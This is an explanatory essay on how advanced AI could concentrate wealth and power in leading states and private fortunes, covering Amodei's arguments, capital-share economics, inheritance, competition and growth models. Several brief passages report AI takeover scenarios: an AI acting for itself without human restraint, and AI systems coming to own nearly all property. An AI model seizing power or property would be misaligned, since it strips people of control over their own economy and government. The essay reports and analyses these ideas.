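# How AI could concentrate power and wealth in the United States, China and a few private fortunes

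## The argument that AI will concentrate wealth and power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might leave a few states, companies and people with a far larger share of the world's income, wealth and military strength than anyone holds today. Writers who expect this tend to make one of two arguments. In the first, the country with the best AI, most likely the United States or China, pulls further ahead of every other country and may end up able to dictate to all of them. In the second, machines do work that people now do for pay, so income moves from workers to the owners of the machines, and then from many owners to few. In both arguments, AI that could do people's work would weaken the leverage that ordinary people have over governments, which need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and over companies, which need staff.

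Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay of January 2026, tells both stories at length. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and his shares in it were worth $19.7 billion at the price of its stock-market launch in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Reporters noticed early that his position was awkward, and Quartz described him as standing on "a podium built out of venture capital". Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, did not doubt his sincerity but thought the essay was also marketing, since its remedies suit Anthropic's brand. Amodei has replied, in a podcast interview covered by Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, that warning about risks is against the company's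 commercial interest. That reply is more convincing for warnings about dangerous models than for warnings about wealth, because a forecast that AI companies will earn trillions is good news for anyone who owns shares in one.

### Income, wealth and control

Arguments about inequality often slide between income, wealth and power, and AI could change any of them without changing the others.

Economists divide a country's yearly income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and company shares. A rise in the capital share does not by itself create large private fortunes. If pension funds held most company shares, for example, much of the extra income would go to retired workers.

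Wealth is usually measured as net worth, the market value of a person's assets minus their debts at a given moment. A company founder's net worth consists mostly of unsold shares, so it can change by enormous sums without any money changing hands. During November 2026, Forbes cut its estimate of the fortune of Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, by $44 billion, to $133 billion, because Nvidia's share price had fallen by about a quarter, according to *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

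Owning a large stake in a company is different from controlling it. Huang owns about 3.58% of Nvidia and each share carries one vote, so he cannot choose the board that employs him. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts him with Mark Zuckerberg, who owns 13.4% of Meta, the parent company of Facebook, but has about 60% of the votes because one class of his shares carries ten votes each. Anthropic's founders have separated ownership from control even further. *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* (Sloan) reports that each of the seven owns about 1.3% of the company, worth some $24 billion, and that a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes between them. Huang is more than five times as rich on paper as Amodei but has much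 less control over his company.

Amodei fears that a small group could grow rich enough to steer public policy, while citizens whose work the economy no longer needed lost their means of pushing back. Controlling a company does not mean controlling a government, so the group would have to turn its money into political influence, which wealth does not guarantee.

### The kind of AI in question

Both stories assume a technology much more capable than a good chatbot. Amodei calls it "powerful AI" and describes it as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker would, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks readers to imagine 50 million such people appearing somewhere in about 2027.

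The population of that country would depend on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Amodei expects that the chips used to train a powerful model could also run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Whoever owns more compute therefore has, roughly, more workers. The quality of those workers also matters, which is why much of the discussion concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

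In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate that Anthropic's best model could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. As of December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They have not brought full automation, in which machines can do all the mental and physical work that people do, at lower cost.

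Early in 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true inside Anthropic but wrong elsewhere, with AI writing 20% to 40% of code in most other businesses in January 2026. Amodei had judged what the models could do better than how fast other people would use them. His record suggests caution about forecasts of adoption, on which the argument about wages and fortunes heavily depends.

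### A state that pulls ahead

Amodei finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled the country of geniuses and no other country had an equivalent. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the size of the lead required depends on the period, since a weapon that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. A state that could ruin its rivals but could not survive their retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

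A lead in AI gets a country to that point only if several other things are true:

1. Very capable AI converts into power over other states, whether through faster economic growth, better weapons and cyberattacks, or surveillance and propaganda.
2. The lead feeds itself. AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, and Amodei thinks that models may build their successors unaided within one or two years, after which the leader could be hard to catch.
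3. Rivals cannot close the gap through technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, publication, copying or theft.
4. Older deterrents, nuclear weapons above all, fail or never come into play.
5. A government has command of the systems and is willing to press its advantage.

Amodei regards chips and the tools for making them as the tightest bottleneck on the spread of AI, and he wants the United States to stop selling either to China. Software is harder to restrict because some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Even for chips, he claims only a delay of a few years, since China would eventually make its own. The self-feeding loop would have to produce a lasting advantage within those years, or the leader would gain little more than a head start.

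His argument about nuclear weapons is weaker than the rest. He suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, blind the satellites that detect launches, or win a country over so gradually that no moment seemed right for a nuclear response. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a good reason for precaution, but it gives little support to a prediction that deterrence will fail.

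Whether a lead in AI concentrates power also depends on whether its holder is willing to use it. After 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not use that monopoly to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells Bostrom's explanation that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that many of the restraints on people would not apply to an artificial system. Bostrom's point concerns an AI that acts for itself. A government that owns powerful AI is still made up of people, who may remain cautious.

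A more modest version of the argument doesn't need most of the list. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that if machines did the policing, several rival powers could each repress their own populations indefinitely, even if none could defeat the others.

Amodei also ranks the actors that worry him. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second in AI and has an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies that are strong in AI come next. Their safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on the public rely partly on the fact that many people would have to cooperate, but very few people are needed to operate AI tools. Third are undemocratic states with large data centres. They do not train frontier models, but they could seize the data centres and run such models there. AI companies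 come last. They have the compute, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and apparatus of a state.

Other people would rank this list differently. Amodei weighs access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression. Someone who cared mostly about access would put the United States first, since he says it leads China. Someone who feared private wealth more than governments might put AI companies first. When Elon Musk's fortune first passed $1 trillion in June 2026, a critic in CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO* called it "a new pinnacle of oligarchy". Amodei worries least about AI companies, the only category on the list that he belongs to, and he concedes that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to judge them.

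### From wages to owners, and from many owners to few

The worry that large fortunes keep growing on their own is older than the worry about AI. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy, existing fortunes grow faster than wages, and inheritance passes the gap on to the next generation. The AI argument rests instead on workers being replaced by something that other people own. It does not fit Piketty's condition easily, because Amodei thinks growth of 10% to 20% a year is possible, and returns on capital would have to be higher still.

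The argument only works if that replacement is unusually thorough. About 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, and when machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei expects AI to be different because it covers such a wide range of mental abilities that it would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. If he is wrong, wages hold up and the capital share need not rise much.

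If he is right, income will shift away from workers, but it could go to several places. If many developers sold equally good models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and customers would gain. For the money to stay with AI companies or the chipmakers that supply them, those companies need lasting market power. A few people must also own the companies that keep the money. A country could have a very high capital share and no new oligarchs if all its citizens held shares through a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or payments to citizens. Governments must also fail to tax the gains back, and the resulting fortunes must buy influence over those governments. Amodei already sees this last step beginning in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the US government and in that government's hostility to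 regulating AI.

### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei takes the value of all labour as $60 trillion a year, which must be a worldwide figure because it is about twice the GDP of the United States. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour, at a fifth of what people cost, would have revenue of $60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion a year. He imagines investors valuing the company at about $30 trillion, ten times its revenue, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions".

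A quarter of all the paid work on earth is a lot for one company to do, and Amodei is inconsistent about whether a single company would do it. In the body of his essay, AI companies, semiconductor companies and perhaps the firms that build on them earn the $3 trillion between them; only in a footnote does one company earn it all. If the figure is for the whole industry, the $30 trillion is divided among the shareholders of many companies.

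The discount also means that four-fifths of the gain goes to the AI company's customers. People doing that quarter of the work would cost $15 trillion, and the company charges $3 trillion, so its customers save $12 trillion. This arithmetic doesn't determine whether the savings end up with the shareholders of other large firms or with the people who shop from them.

Ten times revenue is a reasonable multiple by current standards. Financial Express' *$965bn valuation fuels $8bn net worth* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its sales were running at $47 billion a year. That is a multiple of about 20. But investors pay such multiples because they expect growth, and a company that already did a quarter of the world's work would have less room to grow.

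A founder's shares are worth $1 trillion when the company's value reaches $1 trillion divided by the fraction of the company the founder owns.

| Stake | Whose stake it resembles | Company value needed for $1 trillion | Value of the stake at $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.4% | Musk in SpaceX | $2.1 trillion | $14.5 trillion |
| 4% | a round figure, a little above Huang's in Nvidia | $25 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
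| 1.3% | each Anthropic founder | $77 trillion | $0.39 trillion |

The top row comes from a filing covered in The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). It somewhat overstates Musk's stake because it counts 1.3 billion restricted shares and 350 million that he could obtain through options. Musk has said that his fully vested share is lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Rises Overnight*. Before trading began, CBS News put his stake at 42%, excluding options, which would make the threshold $2.4 trillion.

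If the company is worth $30 trillion, a founder must own at least 3.3% of it for that stake to be worth $1 trillion. "Well into the trillions" is therefore a poor inference for founders who have sold most of the company to pay for chips or split it seven ways, though it is sound for someone who has kept a very large stake. Amodei's 1.3% would be worth about $390 billion. Sloan reports that the seven founders keep their 50.1% of the votes as long as they together hold 2% of the ordinary shares they owned when Anthropic went public, so they could give away nearly all of that wealth and still control the company.

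## Economic theory on AI, wages and the ownership of capital

Amodei starts his calculation at the point where companies already collect $3 trillion a year for work that people used to do. Economists start earlier, by asking how a country divides its income between workers and owners as machines multiply and improve. They then ask, separately, how many owners there are.

### Adding machines to a fixed workforce

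Capital, in this literature, means everything productive other than labour, including tools, factories, chips and robots. If a country builds many more machines while its workforce stays the same size, the owners have more machines to rent out, but each machine earns less because firms fill the most valuable uses first. The share of income that goes to capital can therefore rise or fall.

Whether adding capital raises or lowers its share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and adding more of one raises its share of income, but when it is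 below 1 they are gross complements, and adding more of one lowers its share.

Economists usually write this down as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here s is the elasticity and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. In a competitive market a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is aK^(r−1) × Y^(1−r). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

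capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

If K = L = 1 and a = 1/3, the capital share starts at one third. The effect of a tenfold increase in capital per worker then depends on s. If s = 0.6, then r = −2/3, K^r is about 0.215, and the share falls to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.667), or about 10%. If s = 2, then r = 1/2, K^r is about 3.16, and the share rises to 1.054 / (1.054 + 0.667), or about 61%. If s = 1, the share stays at one third.

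| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | s = 0.6 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (from 33%) | 10% | 33% | 61% |
| Output per worker | × 1.6 | × 2.2 | × 3.0 |
| Wage | × 2.1 | × 2.2 | × 1.7 |
| Total income of capital owners | × 0.46 | × 2.2 | × 5.4 |

With an elasticity of 0.6, the owners have ten times as many machines, but their total income from them falls by more than half. Output also can't rise above about 1.8 times its starting level, however many machines the country builds, because there are not enough people to use them. There is no such limit with an elasticity of 2. Wages rise in all three columns, so pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls.

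### Piketty before and after full automation

Piketty's account of history depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. Otherwise, saving by the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages, so rising inequality corrects itself. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past for this reason, but that AI will probably make his account accurate in the future.

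The evidence on the past mostly supports them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity, from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has long stayed between about 20% and 40%, without rising steadily as the amount of machinery grew enormously. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

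Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce relative to output. With an elasticity below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the anomaly disappears after correcting for depreciation and relative prices and leaving out housing. Rognlie also found that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and companies' markups, neither of which involves machines replacing people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses this result as a warning to modellers.

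All these estimates are for machines that need people to run them. A hammer is of little use without someone to swing it, but robots that can use hammers and build more robots stay useful as they multiply. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" in a slightly weaker sense than usual, to mean that machines are abundant and can make every product or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even be well paid, but production would no longer depend on them. The elasticity would then be above 1, and the self-correction that prevented Piketty's spiral would stop.

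The 2,419 estimates cannot test this, since no such economy has existed. The conclusion nearly follows from the definition of full automation, and the hard question is whether AI will achieve it. Almost full automation could have the opposite result. If AI made most things very cheap but some valued services still needed people, spending would shift towards those services and the labour share could rise.

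### Automation and wages

The table above shows the effect of adding machines while the methods of production stay fixed. AI also lets machines do tasks that people used to do. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model this with the formula Y = K^α × L^(1−α), in which the elasticity is 1 and automation raises the capital share, α.

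With k for capital per worker, the wage is (1 − α)k^α. When α increases slightly, machines take over some of the work, which lowers the wage in proportion to 1/(1 − α), but output also rises, which raises the wage in proportion to the logarithm of k. Firms want to automate as soon as k is above 1, in the units of the model. But if α is one third, wages rise only when k is above e^1.5, or about 4.5, so when k is between 1 and 4.5, automation is profitable for firms but lowers wages.

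Automation's effect on pay depends on how much capital a country already has. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) extends this result to any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, in which doubling every input doubles output. The labour share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. The paper estimates that today's labour share is above that level, so more automation would raise average wages while reducing the labour share. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if labour and AI are complements. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall.

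Workers may do better in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz show that, in the simplest long-run version of the model, higher returns lead people to invest until the return on capital falls back to its usual level. The gains then go to whoever supplies the inputs that people cannot make more of. If labour is the only such input, workers end up better off. If land or minerals are also scarce, their owners can take the gains, and they take all of them when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

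Economic theory does not settle whether AI will raise or lower pay. It more strongly supports the claim that workers' share of income will fall, and that share matters more for the concentration of power. If pay doubles while capital income grows fiftyfold, workers are richer but receive a much smaller share of total income.

### Whether accumulation would stop

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but questions how far. He points out that the share could go from 30% to 70% and stay there, and that it would approach 100% only under one of two extreme conditions: either people have no comparative advantage left in any task, or capital keeps growing relative to labour forever.

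Capital keeps growing only while one more machine earns enough for investors to buy it. In the CES example with s = 2, the return on a machine falls as machines multiply, but never below a third of its starting level. If machines initially earned 15% a year before depreciation, the floor would be 5%. An investor who loses 5% a year to depreciation and wants a 3% return for waiting needs 8%, so they would stop buying before the return fell to the floor. Easy substitution of machines for workers is therefore not enough to keep capital growing, and machines would also have to become much more productive.

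Albrecht thinks that rapid progress raises the required return further, because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. He suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value in a year. If investors also require a 3% return for waiting, a machine would have to earn 33% a year, and keep earning it no matter how many machines there were.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the required 33% return applies to a falling price. A chip that costs $30,000 must earn $9,900 a year. If obsolescence lowers the price by 30% a year, a chip of the same power costs about $5,000 after five years and must earn only about $1,700 a year. Obsolescence hurts the owner of the old chip but makes it cheaper for everyone to add computing capacity. Physical wear and shortages of land or energy support Albrecht's argument better. But a robot that could build a copy of itself every two years would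 return about 50% a year, well above the required 33%.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz impatiently asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. Albrecht's fair answer is that people would have to live through the transition. For the concentration of wealth and power, Albrecht's scenario is not very different from Trammell and Patel's. A capital share of 70% would be roughly double today's, and almost all the questions about who owns the capital would be the same.

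### Demand for human work

People might also keep paying for human work because a human did it. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects listeners to prefer human podcasters, lovers to be unimpressed by gifts from a robot factory, and human art to become more valuable as AI art becomes common. He and Amodei both cite the move out of farming but draw opposite lessons from it. Thompson concludes that new work will appear again, in jobs nobody can describe in advance.

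Trammell took this seriously enough to write a long reply, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which begins by making Thompson's case more rigorous than Thompson did. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give this consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much people value the last unit. With L fixed at 1, human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human work could in principle restore the labour share completely. Trammell thinks standard models hide this possibility because they combine all goods into a single "output" and assume people divide their budgets the same way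 however rich they become.

He still expects the labour share to fall. The formula treats machine-made goods as a single product, but inventors keep adding new ones before people tire of the old. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now. Its maker could control the supply and its fans were loyal, but rivals kept introducing other drinks. Human-made goods also take up time. People at a concert miss an evening of whatever entertainment machines can provide by then, so some would turn down a free ticket. Buyers who want to be ahead of someone else, such as armies, may never have enough.

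Trammell says these arguments vary in rigour. The soda comparison is especially open to doubt, because people may be more attached to other people than to a soft drink. But the market for human performance is currently small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP. Even if human-made goods kept the labour share high, a few stars might collect most of the money, so Thompson's argument is stronger for the labour share than for ordinary people's pay.

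### From many owners to few

A shift of income towards capital immediately makes a country more unequal, because capital is spread much less evenly than wages. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

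Rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes little to an automated economy. Company shares are the assets most likely to gain. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the country owns 1%. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, these figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90, so the true figure must be higher.

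All of this would happen once, as income from capital replaced wages. For inequality to keep growing afterwards, some people's wealth has to keep growing faster than other people's. When nearly all income comes from investments, a person's wealth grows at roughly their rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that income they save. The rich tend to save a larger fraction and earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments had the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and he thought this was because a big fund can afford better managers and a wider choice of investments.

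Small differences in how fast wealth grows matter a great deal if they last. The table shows a group that starts with 10% of a country's wealth, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5% a year.

| Growth of the group's wealth | Its share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6% a year | 15% | 22% | 43% |
| 7% a year | 22% | 42% | 83% |

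If the group's wealth grows by 7% a year and everyone else's by 5%, the group owns half of everything after about 117 years. Full automation could make this much quicker, because Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5%. If the group's wealth grew by 42% a year and everyone else's by 30%, again 1.4 times as fast, the group would own half after 25 years.

These figures treat the group as a single owner that never dies or goes broke, but real families divide their estates. Splitting a fortune between two heirs every 30 years has the same effect as losing about 2.3% a year, enough to cancel a two-point advantage for descendants who do not marry someone equally rich. Luck, by contrast, increases concentration. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses a model from the economists Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises the return on wealth and random growth widens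 the gaps at the top of the distribution.

#### Private companies and founders

In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote, a trend they call the "privatization of returns". More and more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily judge and that the company would rather keep secret. Small savers, unlike large investors, cannot pay experts to examine this technology, so they would offer less for the same share, and the company has less reason to sell to the public.

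The effect is strongest while a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, for example, came six months before the public could buy its shares. Ordinary savers have some access to young companies through public firms that invest in them, as Microsoft did in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might also make private technology easier to value, or small savings easier to pool. They doubt these changes would close the gap in returns, and think it very unlikely that the poor would ever earn more than the rich.

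Founders' large stakes make each generation more unequal, but founders also bring new people to the top and stop the biggest investors of the past from collecting all the growth. Trammell and Patel think that full automation would end this turnover, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that someone owned. An ambitious person with no money would then have nothing to contribute that an investor could not buy.

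#### Inheritance and risk

Today most people who retire with some wealth saved it from their wages. Without wages, children would depend on what their parents had and how much they passed on. An heir's spending would be the surest way for a fortune to shrink, and neither that heir nor later descendants could earn the money back. Rich families would therefore have good reason to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could also outgrow most private owners. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but they would still grow quickly if returns were several times that.

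How much risk people took would also affect their share of wealth. Imagine an investment that gains 60% or loses 40% each year with equal probability. It gains 10% on average, but a person who puts everything into it will typically lose about 2% a year, because a good year followed by a bad one turns $100 into $96. Someone who keeps about 42% of their money in it and the rest in cash will typically gain about 2% a year. The 42% comes from the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth but doesn't help people who start with nothing. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed the rule would almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

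#### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital or its income could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would pay much of it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax and a government takes half of their return. Firms must then pay 8% to attract the same money, so they buy fewer machines, which lowers wages if machines still make workers more productive. Firms cut back further when machines and workers can easily replace each other. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

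The objection is strong for a long transition in which most people still live on wages, but much weaker once wages are a small part of income. It also leaves out what the government does with the money. Mowshowitz notes that redistribution can reduce inequality, and that in a very rich economy a small tax would pay for a great deal. Korinek and Stiglitz add that some gains from automation would be windfalls, which governments could tax with little or no harm to investment because the owners did nothing to bring them about. Trammell and Patel themselves accept that taxing capital would slow growth, and more so in an automated economy than now.

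### Scale and competition in AI development

This section has so far discussed owners of capital in general. Whether a few AI companies would collect an unusually large amount of the income depends on how much AI costs to make and how hard those companies compete.

Training a model costs far more than running one more copy of it. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work. A company that sells a billion units has an average cost of $6, and one that sells ten billion has an average cost of $1.50. The larger company can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also find economies of scope, meaning that one model can serve many markets. They write that if AI could do any kind of work, the market for these models would be the entire economy.

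User data may push in the same direction. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. In the model, a strong enough loop tips the industry towards a natural monopoly, even if no company does anything anticompetitive. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists and researchers therefore earn little from it, while companies able to gather and process it on a large scale collect most of its value. The paper calls the extreme case, with a single owner or very few, a "capital singularity".

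Cheap copying also hurts the AI companies. Vincent and colleagues mention that laboratories try to train their own models on the output of the leading ones. The market has so far become more crowded. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with a better model, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

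The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that prices for language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight, and none kept that position for more than a few months. Open-weight models helped to hold prices down. In Amodei's example, customers kept four-fifths of the gain from cheaper work, and competition like this could leave them with more.

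Lower prices per unit have not necessarily made AI cheaper to use, because AI agents use far more units per task. Fierce competition may not last either. If prices only cover running costs, no company recovers the $5 billion cost of training, and some must eventually leave the market, merge, or find customers who will pay more. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, especially where the companies that own chips and data centres also sell the models. Its figures are good evidence against a monopoly in models now, but much weaker evidence about the market after some companies have left or merged.

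Even cheap AI would not by itself spread wealth widely. Trammell and Patel observe that most of the gains from railways went to people who moved goods on them, not to the engineers or owners. The winners from cheap AI might likewise be the companies that use it, whose shares also belong mostly to the rich. Everyone would benefit from the lower prices only if those companies also competed with one another.

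### Countries that sell cheap labour

For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful workers more productive. Machines that replaced those workers would remove this advantage. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a country that owns no capital and exports simple manufactured goods, such as textiles, to pay for food. Automation elsewhere lowers what the world market pays for the labour that goes into those goods. World output rises, but the country's income falls in absolute terms, and the loss could be disastrous for people already near subsistence.

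Countries with some capital may gain or lose, depending on how much they have. If the world's capital share is one third and capital per worker is twice the level at which firms begin to automate, the model implies that a small increase in automation makes a country poorer if it has less than about 44% of the world's average capital per worker. Exporters of oil or minerals could suffer similarly if AI reduced the need for natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz think China, whose economy has already changed a great deal, may be among the winners.

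A government can tax people who gain from automation to compensate those who lose their jobs to it, provided that both groups live in the same country. There is no comparable arrangement between countries. Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they began with. They make a partial exception for places with valuable natural resources, such as the Gulf states, but such resources earn only about 5% of world income, and in many poor countries foreigners own a large part of them.

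AI's overall effect on poor countries is less certain than its effect on their exports. The OECD expects countries that do not develop AI to gain from using it, although most of the profits from making it would go elsewhere. Robot factories could also be built wherever energy and land are cheap. They would add to a poor country's output, but their earnings would go to foreign owners unless local people or their government held shares. Korinek and Stiglitz also stress that innovation can make workers more useful, as the microscope and the thermometer did.

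### What the models assume

Models of this kind are useful for showing which conditions are enough to produce a result. Mowshowitz dislikes Trammell and Patel's essay but grants that its conclusion follows from its premises by basic maths. If machines can do all the work, the rich save more and earn more, and nobody redistributes, then wealth concentrates without limit. Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will arrive.

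Mowshowitz objects to the essay's unstated premises. For its argument to hold, people must stay in control of the machines, own most of the capital, and be able to make sensible investment decisions even though the machines are far cleverer than they are. Legal systems must also keep respecting private property, however large the holdings become. He finds this combination absurd. He expects AI systems would soon own nearly all property if they could own any, and he doubts that an economy run by them would work if they could not.

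Thompson raises a similar doubt in his Stratechery essay. He thinks it would be odd for AI to become capable of everything and still be subject to the property law of 2025. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with that, and would happily be a thousand times richer while someone else owned a galaxy, but he worries that great wealth turns into power.

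Doubts about whether property law will hold do not make concentration less likely. The law protects a trillionaire's fortune, but it also protects a retired worker's pension, and the worker has fewer other ways to defend it. If ownership stopped counting, whoever could control the machines would in practice own them. Dividing them equally would still require a government willing and able to do it, and production functions do not model governments.

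## Growth models in which one country outgrows the rest

Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes under full automation to stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital. Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, considers a far less even outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The country that leads in AI, probably the United States or China, might end up producing more than 99% of world output just by growing faster, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

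### How a small lead could become a large one

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size after a century of growth at the same rate.

Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Davidson thinks full automation could cause this, because a country could then use its output to make more workers. More machines would produce more output, which would pay for more machines. He illustrates the idea with this equation:

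Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

If a country's growth rate at any moment equals a constant k times its output, an economy twice the size has twice the growth rate. Output after t years is then Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is output at the start. For illustration, if k is 1/300 and two economies start at 30 and 20, after nine years the larger has reached 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 and the smaller 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50.

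| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 9 | 300 | 50 | 6 to 1 |

In year 10 the larger economy would become infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a limited period.

Both economies are on the same path. The smaller one reaches 30 after five years and is always exactly five years behind. This lag produces a larger gap in output when growth is faster. In Davidson's more realistic example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader's economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

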